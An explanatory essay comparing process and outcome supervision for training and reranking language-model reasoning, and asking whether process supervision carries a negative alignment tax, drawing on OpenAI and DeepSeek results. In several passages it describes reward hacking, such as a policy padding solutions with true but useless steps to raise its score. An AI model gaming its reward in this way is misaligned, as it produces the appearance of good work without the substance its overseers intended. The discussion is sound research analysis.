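# Does Rewarding Correct Reasoning Steps Cost a Model Capability or Add to It?

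## Process supervision, outcome supervision and the alignment tax

Process supervision gives a language model feedback on each step of the reasoning it writes out to solve a problem, regardless of the final answer, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. AI safety researchers have mostly favoured process supervision as safer, and safer methods usually reduce performance somewhat. But OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision also produced more correct answers in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then described how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model with rewards on final answers, and it has been an open question since then whether process supervision adds to capability or reduces it.

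### Policies and reward models

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, usually one step per line. The model that writes it is called the policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) treats the policy as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step. A reward model is a separate language model used only to score what the policy has written.

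An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on final results, which a program can supply when the right answer is known. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, which people have usually had to provide. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Their PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. A single doubtful step can therefore give the whole solution a low score. Five steps at 0.95 each score about 0.77, but lowering one of them to 0.10 reduces the score to about 0.08.

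Developers use reward models in two ways, reranking and policy training. Reranking, also called best-of-N, improves results without changing the policy. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Reranking is usually compared with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among many samples and needs no reward model. Policy training changes the policy so that it writes better solutions. Uesato and colleagues did this by sampling 96 candidates at a time, keeping those that passed a check or scored best, and fine-tuning the policy to imitate them.

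Training is a much harder test of a reward model than reranking. In reranking, the reward model only has to sort solutions from a fixed policy, whereas in training the policy changes in whatever way raises the score, even where the score is wrong. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gets a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. For instance, if every correct step earns a reward, a policy can earn more by padding its solutions with true but useless steps.

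### A worked example

A school has 8 boxes of 15 pencils. It gives 4 pencils to each of 18 pupils, and two teachers split the rest equally. One of the teachers already had 10 pencils. How many does that teacher have now? The answer is 34. Here are two attempts, with the labels each would receive.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 × 15 = 120 pencils | 8 × 15 = 120 pencils |
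| Step 2 | 18 × 4 = 72 given away | 18 × 4 = 72 given away |
| Step 3 | 120 − 72 = 58 left | 120 − 72 = 58 left |
| Step 4 | 58 ÷ 2 = 29 each | 58 ÷ 2 = 24 each |
| Step 5 | 29 + 10 = 39 | 24 + 10 = 34 |
| Outcome label | wrong | right |
| Process labels | steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong | steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong |

Both solutions make the same mistake at step 3, where the remainder should be 48. Solution B makes a second mistake at step 4 that happens to cancel the first.

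When Uesato and colleagues train an ORM, they label every step of a solution according to whether its final answer is correct. Two sound steps in solution A are therefore labelled "incorrect", and two false steps in solution B are labelled "correct". Solution A alone doesn't show which step is wrong. The ORM can learn that only from many solutions, because those with 58 at step 3 seldom reach the correct answer. This is the credit-assignment problem, and Lightman and colleagues believe that process supervision performs well because it makes the problem easier. They add that the problem is worst on hard questions, where most solutions contain an error somewhere and another "incorrect" label adds little information.

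Under process supervision, a labeller checks the steps of a solution in order until the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues then mark that step and all later ones as incorrect, because their label records whether the steps so far are correct. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling there to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of supervision then give the same information about a solution with no mistakes, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake when there is one.

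That accounting assumes that the outcome label correctly indicates whether a solution contains a mistake, which is false for solution B. A trace error is a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues count trace errors separately from wrong answers because, for safety, they care most about errors that an easy check would miss. They give teaching as an example. A program can filter out the solution that ends in 39, but the one that ends in 34 would reach the pupils.

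### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning turns such verdicts into changes in the policy. The policy samples several solutions to a question, each solution gets a number as its reward, and an update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. "Better" needs a reference point. The algorithm that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization, takes it from the group of samples itself. If the solutions to one question earn rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the advantage of solution i is

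A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the pencil problem: A, B, a fully sound solution C, and a solution D that ends in 30. Matching the final answers against 34 gives rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages −1, +1, +1 and −1. The update pushes B up exactly as hard as C, false steps included. Had C been the only success, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each of the others −0.58, so a rare success on a hard question moves the policy more. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question.

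DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions per question. For reasoning tasks, its rewards came from fixed rules, such as comparing the answer with the known one in mathematics, or checking code with a compiler and test cases in programming. These are called verifiable rewards, and they need no reward model. The same arithmetic works with step scores. A PRM scores every step of every solution in the group, and the trainer normalizes all the scores together. Each point in a solution then gets the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end there or later. If the PRM catches the slip in solution B, that solution would no longer get the same push as solution C.

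### The alignment tax

The term "alignment tax" is older than this dispute. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. He defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

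People have measured the alignment tax in different ways. The proposition *aligning adds time*, which Alignment Forum readers could vote on, is that a responsible project would need at least 50% longer than one cutting every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. LessWrong's wiki entry *alignment tax* includes developers' time, extra compute and lost performance.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first papers to measure the alignment tax, which it treated as lost performance. Its alignment method was just a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with the prompt than without it, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of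 every size did slightly worse with the prompt. So the tax could be positive or negative, depending on the model's size and the task.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a positive alignment tax, the usual kind, in which alignment training lowers capability. They trained GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT, and its scores fell on several public benchmarks of question answering and translation. Mixing updates on the original pretraining text into the training recovered most of the loss, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the benchmarks.

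An alignment tax is negative when the safer method performs better. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post, urges researchers to look for such methods, and its readers raised two objections that bear on process supervision. One reader thought that zero is the natural minimum, because if a technique raises both safety and capability, a developer can leave out the part that serves safety and probably end up with an even more capable model. This objection seems weaker against process supervision than against most methods, since the same labels improve the answers and make the reasoning acceptable to people. Another reader argued that cost-effectiveness is what counts, so a laboratory that could have bought more capability by spending the same money elsewhere has paid a tax, however much its safer model improved.

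The point about money is a good one, and it belongs in the definition. For process supervision the tax is

T = score(outcome method) − score(process method), at an equal budget

T is positive if process supervision reduces capability and negative if it increases it. "Equal budget" is hard to define because several things could be held equal. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the sign of T can change.

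| Held equal | Outcome method | Process method | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: 10,000 labelled solutions each | 62 | 70 | −8 |
| Training compute | 74 | 71 | +3 |
| Compute at use: 64 samples each, reranked | 76 | 80 | −4 |

Process supervision does better in the row for labels because each labelled solution carries more information. It does worse in the row for training compute, because running a PRM over every sampled solution takes compute that the outcome method spends on further training. At use, two reward models of the same size need the same compute, and the PRM picks better solutions. Even the row for labels could favour outcome supervision if the budget were money, since a program can check a known answer for almost nothing while a person has to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues report something close to this. They infer from their scaling curves that a small amount of process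 supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision lead to similar performance, which would put T near zero.

Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability, a development tax is the expense of labellers, compute and researchers' time, and a time-to-deployment tax is a delay in release. Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra compute needed at inference to make up for it. If the safer model always needs the better of two samples to match the less safe one, it uses twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%.

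### Why the sign matters

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. Outcome supervision instead uses results as a proxy for good behaviour, which a model can learn to exploit. They also expect process supervision to produce more legible reasoning, meaning that a person or a weaker model can easily follow and check it.

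Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, because the tax gives them an incentive to use models that are more capable but less aligned. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch language model suppliers. If T is zero or below, a developer who cares only about sales has no reason to avoid process supervision. If T is above zero, either somebody has to want the safety enough to accept the tax, or a common standard has to impose it on every competitor.

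There are four main positions on T. The OpenAI team held in 2023 that process supervision adds capability, at least in mathematics, so that T is negative. DeepSeek's work supports the view that outcome rewards are enough, and that scoring the steps adds expense and reward hacking without improving the answers. A third camp, which can draw on the results of Uesato and colleagues, thinks T depends on whether anyone can check the answers. On this view, outcome labels give similar accuracy with less labelling where a final answer is easy to check, but the steps need feedback too where the reasoning itself has to be right. The last position is that strict process supervision, with no reward for results, reduces capability but is still worth using.

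## The case that process supervision adds capability

The claim of a negative alignment tax rests on one set of experiments at OpenAI. Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick solutions from the same pool. The model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often. The strength of this evidence depends on how the team built the two models and what they chose not to test.

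### Building the two reward models

A single model, which Lightman and colleagues call the generator, produced all the solutions. They started with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on its own successful solutions, only to make it put each step on a new line, and never changed it afterwards. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems whose answers a program can check.

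Finding people to label the steps took some effort. In a July 2023 talk that OpenAI published, the paper's first author, Hunter Lightman, said the team ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job at slightly better pay. Before the main phase, each labeller had to mark 30 control questions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Labellers could see the right final answer to a problem but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving it.

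Under the labelling instructions, a step was negative unless it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A step that met all three criteria was positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it didn't. So a true statement could still be labelled negative if it skipped too much algebra for a reader to check.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. Without an answer key, process and outcome supervision would therefore take them about the same amount of work, because checking whether a solution is correct also means looking for its first mistake.

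The ORM was trained on different solutions from the PRM. For PRM800K, the team had mostly shown labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because they expected labels on these to improve it most. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the right answer, which makes it a badly skewed sample for training an ORM to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The team therefore trained the ORM on 100 ordinary samples per problem, labelled by an automatic check of the final answer, which made its training set more than ten times as large as the PRM's. They also tried mixing the PRM800K solutions with ordinary samples, but the ORM did no better.

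For the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its estimates of the probability that each step was correct, while the ORM used its estimate, at the last token, of the probability that the whole solution was correct. A program then checked the final answer of the solution each model scored highest.

### Results on MATH and on new exams

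Lightman and colleagues report these percentages of problems solved, with 1,860 samples per problem on MATH and 100 on the exams.

| Test | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
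| All four exams | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

On MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by 5.8 points, or 29 problems. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points, so the gap is a little over two standard errors. The actual standard error is probably smaller, because both models chose among the same solutions to the same problems. The ORM beat majority voting by only 14 problems, a modest gain for a reward model trained on over a million solutions.

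The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose. This matters for problems that the generator rarely solves. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, ten samples contain a correct solution with probability 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and a hundred samples with probability 87%. Majority voting doesn't help, because the correct answer loses to any wrong answer that appears more than 2% of the time. A reward model can pick out the rare correct solution, but each extra sample may also be a wrong solution that it rates even higher, so larger pools require a more reliable reward model. The PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time. In the talk, Lightman described a long trigonometry problem where 99 solutions contain an algebra error and one doesn't, and said that the PRM could reject the 99.

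A later experiment suggests that the gap between PRMs and ORMs often grows with more samples, but not always. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared PRMs and an ORM on much smaller open models, using automatic rather than human step labels. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy kept rising with more samples for most of the reward models but not for the ORM. With a DeepSeek model of the same size, however, the ORM did very well on grade-school problems. On the same 500 MATH problems that OpenAI used, going from 4 samples to 64 improved accuracy little, and Zhang and colleagues saw reward hacking when the pool of samples was large.

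GPT-4 had probably seen some of MATH's test problems in pretraining, because people discuss them online. Lightman and colleagues expected this to help all three methods about equally, which seems right, but they also collected the exam questions in the table. These come from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC mathematics competitions. The exams came out after OpenAI had assembled the pretraining data. The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, though the four exams add up to 234.

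The PRM came first on all four exams, which is good evidence that its advantage wasn't an artefact of MATH. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. Part of the PRM's overall 9-point lead over the ORM therefore comes from the ORM's poor performance on unfamiliar questions. The PRM beat majority voting by 4 to 9 points on the AP exams and by 20 on the AMC. The tests are also small, and the 9-point gap amounts to about 21 questions.

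### Three kinds of label for the same solutions

Lightman and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of their large comparison, that the two training sets differed in more than the kind of label. One was far bigger, and the other contained solutions the team had chosen to be instructive. Checking only final answers also gives full credit to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it is unclear whether this problem comes from outcome supervision or from the particular benchmark.

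So they ran the comparison again with small models, which they had pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. Collecting human labels for every variation would have cost too much, and the large PRM from the first experiment did the labelling. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator. They then made three copies of each training set, identical except for the labels:

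- answer-checked labels, which say whether the final answer is right
- whole-solution labels, where the large PRM gives one verdict on the entire solution
- step labels, where the large PRM judges each step

Lightman explained in his talk that the whole-solution labels were meant to ensure that the reasoning is good all the way through. Assuming the large PRM makes no mistakes, the three kinds of label for the pencil problem are as follows.

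| Solution | Answer-checked | Whole-solution | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one mistake, ends in 39 | wrong | wrong | steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong |
| B: two mistakes that cancel, ends in 34 | right | wrong | steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 wrong |
| C: no mistakes, ends in 34 | right | right | all correct |

Answer-checked and whole-solution labels disagree only about solutions like B, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. If a reward model does better with whole-solution labels, then these trace errors were hurting its performance. Step labels agree with whole-solution labels about which solutions are sound, and add only the location of the first mistake. If the reward model does better still with step labels, then knowing that location must help.

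When the reward models chose among 500 samples, step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, and whole-solution labels were noticeably better than labels made by checking the final answer. The team trained every reward model three times with different random seeds, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain the result. This is much stronger evidence for process supervision than the headline score of 78.2%, because only the supervision varies. The result also suggests that the advantage doesn't need a model as strong as GPT-4.

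Lightman and colleagues thought a case could be made for either of the two outcome-supervised baselines. Checking the final answer is the more literal form of outcome supervision. But its main weakness is that wrong reasoning can reach the right answer, and they suspected this happens more often in MATH than in other subjects. Whole-solution labels better show how outcome supervision would perform where such flukes are rare. The researchers considered the baseline with whole-solution labels more relevant but encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions.

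The choice of comparison should depend on the question. Whole-solution labels are the right comparison for testing whether knowing the location of a mistake helps. For a developer who wants to know the tax T, answer-checked labels are more relevant, because an answer key provides them at almost no cost. Whole-solution labels are more expensive, and in this experiment they came from a model trained on 800,000 human step labels. The experiment also holds the number of labelled solutions equal, which is only one way to define an equal budget.

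### What the location of a mistake is worth

Lightman and colleagues explain their result by credit assignment, which is hardest on problems where nearly every sample fails. On those problems, a step label can give a reward model much more information than a bare "wrong". One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If 98% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong carries about 0.03 bits. If the first mistake is equally likely to be at any of ten steps, learning which step it is carries 3.3 bits, over a hundred times as much. On an easy problem where half the solutions fail, learning that one is wrong already carries a full bit, so the advantage is much smaller. That may be part of the reason Uesato and colleagues, who used grade-school problems, found similar final accuracy with both methods.

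This argument is about how fast a reward model learns, and it leaves open whether an ORM could catch up. In his talk, Lightman asked whether an ORM with infinite data would perform as well as the PRM. He thought false positives explained part of the gap in the small-scale experiment, and that the rest came from the denser feedback and might close "with a lot more data".

Theorists have since worked on how much more data that would be. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome supervision need not be fundamentally harder. They assume that every step earns some reward and that the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Given only the sums, a learner can look for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the totals come out right, and then use its values as if someone had supplied them. For solutions with H steps, the resulting error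 in judging a policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes a given step in a given state to how often that step appears in the data.

The bound grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, and Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms in use. But a learner still needs eight times as much data to keep the same guarantee when solutions become twice as long.

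There are two further reasons for caution in applying the theorem to language models. First, the theorem is powerful because it requires covering only single steps instead of whole solutions, which helps only if different solutions pass through the same states. If the state is all the text so far, as it is for Uesato and colleagues, only one solution can lead to any given last step, so covering the steps is as hard as covering whole solutions. Second, the theorem assumes that step rewards always add up to the outcome, but a human labeller can reject a step in a solution whose outcome is right, as with solution B. The theorem therefore bears on the part of the PRM's advantage that comes from locating mistakes, but bears little on trace errors.

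*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a more favourable estimate for process supervision. It models outcome supervision as a search for one faulty step among n hidden locations, and derives that this takes roughly n / ln n times as many examples as supervision with labelled steps. That is 6.7 times as many for a 20-step solution and 21.7 times as many for a 100-step solution. The two results are compatible because n / ln n grows more slowly than n, which keeps it within a polynomial factor.

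The gap can be far wider when a learner has to collect its own data by trial and error. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. The number of attempts needed to learn it grows roughly as d² for known algorithms with step rewards, but exponentially in d with only the outcome. This is a worst case, and they also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under more favourable conditions. Lightman's team at OpenAI trained its reward models on fixed sets of solutions, so the theorem of Jia and colleagues is the closer match to that work.

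### From better ranking to a negative tax

Lightman and colleagues write, "Our results show that process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax." OpenAI's announcement makes almost the same claim but adds "at least in the math domain". The paper gives that limit two sentences later, where it says that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond mathematics. The quoted sentence is unchanged in the version published at ICLR in 2024. In his talk, Lightman said only that "it's possible" that process supervision is an example of a negative tax.

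The first reactions in the press were cool. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CNBC he doubted that the method alone would do much about incorrect results once people were using the system "in the wild" (republished in EPIC, 2023). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, regarded the paper as more of a preliminary observation, according to International Business Times. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, welcomed the work but wanted people to treat it as corporate research, because OpenAI had published the step labels without basic details of the data behind GPT-4. Without those details, outsiders could train their own PRMs on PRM800K, as OpenAI hoped, but could not rerun the large comparison.

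Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized the word "alignment". One found some of the paper's arguments for a negative tax compelling, but pointed out that the experiments were about capability and related to safety only by analogy. Another asked what an unaligned chain of thought would even look like in a mathematics problem. A third was sarcastically "shocked" that more laborious human feedback had produced a better result.

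Solution B is a reasonable, if small, answer to the second reader's question, since it gets an approved result by steps that no teacher would approve. The first reader's objection is harder to answer, because the two halves of OpenAI's claim concern different uses of a reward model. The safety argument is about policy training, in which rewards shape how a model reasons, while the measured capability gain comes from reranking. OpenAI's announcement blurs this difference by saying that OpenAI trained a model to set a new record "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", which sounds as though the model that solved the problems received those rewards. The generator that wrote the solutions did not receive them and stayed the same throughout. The record was set by a system that writes 1,860 solutions and picks one.

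Lightman and colleagues say they deliberately left out reinforcement learning on the generator, which they call a natural next step. In his talk, Lightman described using the labels to train models that write better solutions as an open question. The experiment shows that step labels produce a better judge of mathematical solutions, and that this judge improves the answers of a fixed generator. It did not test whether training the generator would have a negative tax, which is a prediction from that result.

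The team also didn't measure legibility, which they only expected to improve. Their labelling rules support that expectation somewhat, since labellers were supposed to reject steps they couldn't easily verify. But in this experiment the PRM and the ORM chose among solutions from the same model, and a program graded their choices by the final answer alone. Asking people to read the chosen solutions would have shown whether the PRM's were easier to follow than the ORM's. It would also have shown how often each reward model picked a solution like B, which the final-answer score counts as a success.

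## The case that outcome rewards are enough

OpenAI's researchers did not test policy training, but DeepSeek trained its policy with reinforcement learning and gave it no feedback on individual steps. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is the best evidence that outcome rewards are enough. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that reasoning ability depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, rather than on large-scale human annotation. If this is right, step labels add cost and complexity without making a model more capable.

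### Training R1-Zero on answers alone

DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025, alongside a more polished model called R1, and revised its account in January 2026. Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before they use reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. The prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another, with no advice on how to reason. The reward for each solution was

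reward = accuracy + format

with equal weight on the two parts. The accuracy part was a verifiable reward for the result. The format part depended only on whether the reasoning was inside its tags, so the content of the reasoning made no difference. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, neither a PRM nor an ORM.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, each using 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. That is about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as OpenAI's labellers read for PRM800K.

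DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's solutions also grew much longer, although the reward did not favour length. The model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

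R1-Zero also solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems from OpenAI's experiment, making only one attempt at each, while OpenAI's reranking system solved 78.2%. This shows that a developer can reach high accuracy on these problems without step labels. It doesn't show which kind of supervision works better, because DeepSeek started from a newer and probably much stronger model.

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns limit what a model explores, partly because the solutions people write tend to omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. They therefore left out the worked solutions. An intermediate model on the way to R1 allows a rough test of this idea. It first imitated a few thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

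| Test | R1-Zero | Human-style start, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| Codeforces, programming (rating) | 1444 | 1687 |

The mathematics and science scores fit the hypothesis, but the programming scores go against it. The two models also differed in other ways, including an extra reward for reasoning in a single language, which slightly reduced performance.

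The hypothesis is also about imitation, not process supervision. A process reward model scores steps that the policy came up with itself, so it need not push the policy towards human solutions, though it might if the labels reflect human taste. A policy trained on OpenAI's labels, for instance, might learn to avoid correct but unfamiliar moves because they are hard to verify.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

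DeepSeek tried PRMs and abandoned them. The supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives three reasons in a passage on unsuccessful attempts.

One difficulty with rewarding steps is deciding what counts as a step in general reasoning. R1-Zero was not trained to write one step per line, as OpenAI's generator was, and its reasoning could run to thousands of tokens, with false starts and repeated checks.

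DeepSeek also found it hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. Steps are even harder to judge in long reasoning, because a model can correct itself. Suppose a fifth solution to the pencil problem says "120 − 72 = 58", then "wait, that should be 48", and continues without error to 34. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, even the correction would count as incorrect. An answer check gives the solution full marks, which seems fairer here, since a developer would want to reward noticing a mistake. A more lenient labelling rule could allow for corrected mistakes, but somebody would have to define when a mistake counts as corrected.

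The remaining reason is reward hacking. DeepSeek's researchers write that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to keep up with the policy takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. They support this strong claim about hacking by citing earlier work on reward models, not with results from their own PRM. They did see hacking with another learned reward model, which scored how helpful R1's answers were, so they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage.

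Another experiment in DeepSeek's supplement gives some indirect support for distrusting scores on unfinished reasoning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial solution. A setting called λ controls how much the policy's updates rely on those predictions. At the usual value of 0.95, the final reward has only 0.6% of its full weight for a token 100 places before the end, and the predictions supply most of the signal. At 1.0, the final reward has its full weight for every token. On MATH, a 16-billion-parameter model did considerably worse with PPO at 0.95 than with DeepSeek's algorithm, but nearly as well at 1.0. The researchers explain that the final reward is hard to predict halfway through because a model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A PRM's task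 is somewhat different, since it judges whether a step is correct, not whether the solution will succeed.

DeepSeek acknowledged that its PRM was good at reranking solutions and could help guide a search, but said that its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation it required. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, which concern only reranking. DeepSeek's researchers also say that their failures don't mean that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

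### Getting step rewards out of outcomes

R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can work, and the theorem by Jia and colleagues offers a reason why. A learner can convert outcome data into step data with a limited loss of statistical efficiency. It splits its labelled solutions in half and fits a step-reward function to the outcomes in the first half. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and passes that half to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

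One worry is that the function could score one step too high and another too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the total is still right. A new policy that takes only the overrated step would then look better than it is.

The proof deals with this by using states that many solutions share. Some solutions to the pencil problem might reach "48 pencils left" by multiplying and then subtracting, and others by subtracting 4 eighteen times. They might then finish in different ways. For the totals to be right, the errors before that point must cancel the errors after it for every combination of beginning and ending. This can happen only if the error is nearly the same for all the beginnings and nearly the same for all the endings. The learned rewards therefore remain reliable when a new policy combines familiar steps in a new way.

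The coverage condition still requires the new policy's steps to be reasonably common in the data. Suppose each solution has 20 steps with two options at each step, and the data contain each option half the time, while the new policy always takes the first. If solutions pass through shared states, every step the policy takes is at most twice as common in its solutions as in the data, so the coverage factor is 2. If the state is all the text so far, the last step belongs to only one complete solution, which makes up one in 2^20 of the solutions in the data. The factor is then about a million, and the same guarantee requires about half a million times as much data as with shared states.

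Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for language models in their discussion of preference training. Their theorem is more useful in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same state.

Jia and colleagues have another result that doesn't need shared states in the same way, but does need the ability to restart from any point. If a policy completes a partial solution many times, the fraction of correct completions gives its success rate from that point. The advantage of a step is the change in that success rate when the step is added. They prove that a learner that maximizes the total advantage arrives at the same best policy as one that maximizes the outcome, whichever policy completes the solutions.

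In one constructed problem, rewarding the success rate itself leads to a policy that scores at least a third of a point below the best on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice, this reward can also encourage padding. If a solution has a 90% chance of success, a harmless extra step leaves that chance unchanged, so the step earns 0.9 under the success-rate reward but nothing under the advantage, which measures only the change in that chance.

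Advantages give feedback on every step without human labels, which supports the case for outcome rewards. But they measure progress towards the right answer rather than whether each step is correct. In solution B, the false step "58 ÷ 2 = 24" puts the solution back on course for 34, so it would earn a large positive advantage. Advantages spread outcome supervision over the steps, so they miss errors in the trace just as outcome rewards do.

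*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a different approach, and argues that training on outcomes can make a model attend to steps without being told to. The model here is a checker that reads an input R, writes out a thought Z and then predicts an outcome D. Let Y be the pattern of correct and incorrect steps. The information about Y in the thought is at least

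H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model does any checking. The second is the uncertainty due to the model's error rate, P_e, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the correctness of every step is known. Suppose the odds are even beforehand, so the first term is 1 bit, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, so the second is 0.47 bits. If the third is 0.2 bits, the thought must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.33 bits about the steps.

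The guarantee weakens if the model can guess the outcome from the input, if training doesn't reduce its errors, or if outcomes are often correct when the steps are not, or vice versa. Trace errors belong to the last case, so the argument is weakest where process supervision can help most.

Even *The Deterministic Horizon*, whose estimate favours process supervision, recommends it only when a developer can verify a condition called chain non-redundancy. Otherwise, the paper treats process supervision and outcome rewards as equally efficient.

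### Exploration and the base model

The conversion theorem doesn't cover exploration, because it assumes that somebody has already collected the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to find good solutions itself. Chen and colleagues, three of whom proved the conversion theorem, show that the same approach can fail there. A learner that first fits a reward function to outcomes and then uses it to explore can get stuck collecting uninformative data, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the rewards and the estimates of future success together. Under suitable coverage conditions, it needs at most about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm with step rewards, where H is the number of steps.

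The theorem also counts only labelled solutions and leaves out the work of finding a good policy. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied how many times a learner's responses must be checked. In their model, a response has N tokens with k options for each, and exactly one response is correct. An outcome reward shows only whether the whole response is correct, while a step reward shows after each token whether everything so far is correct.

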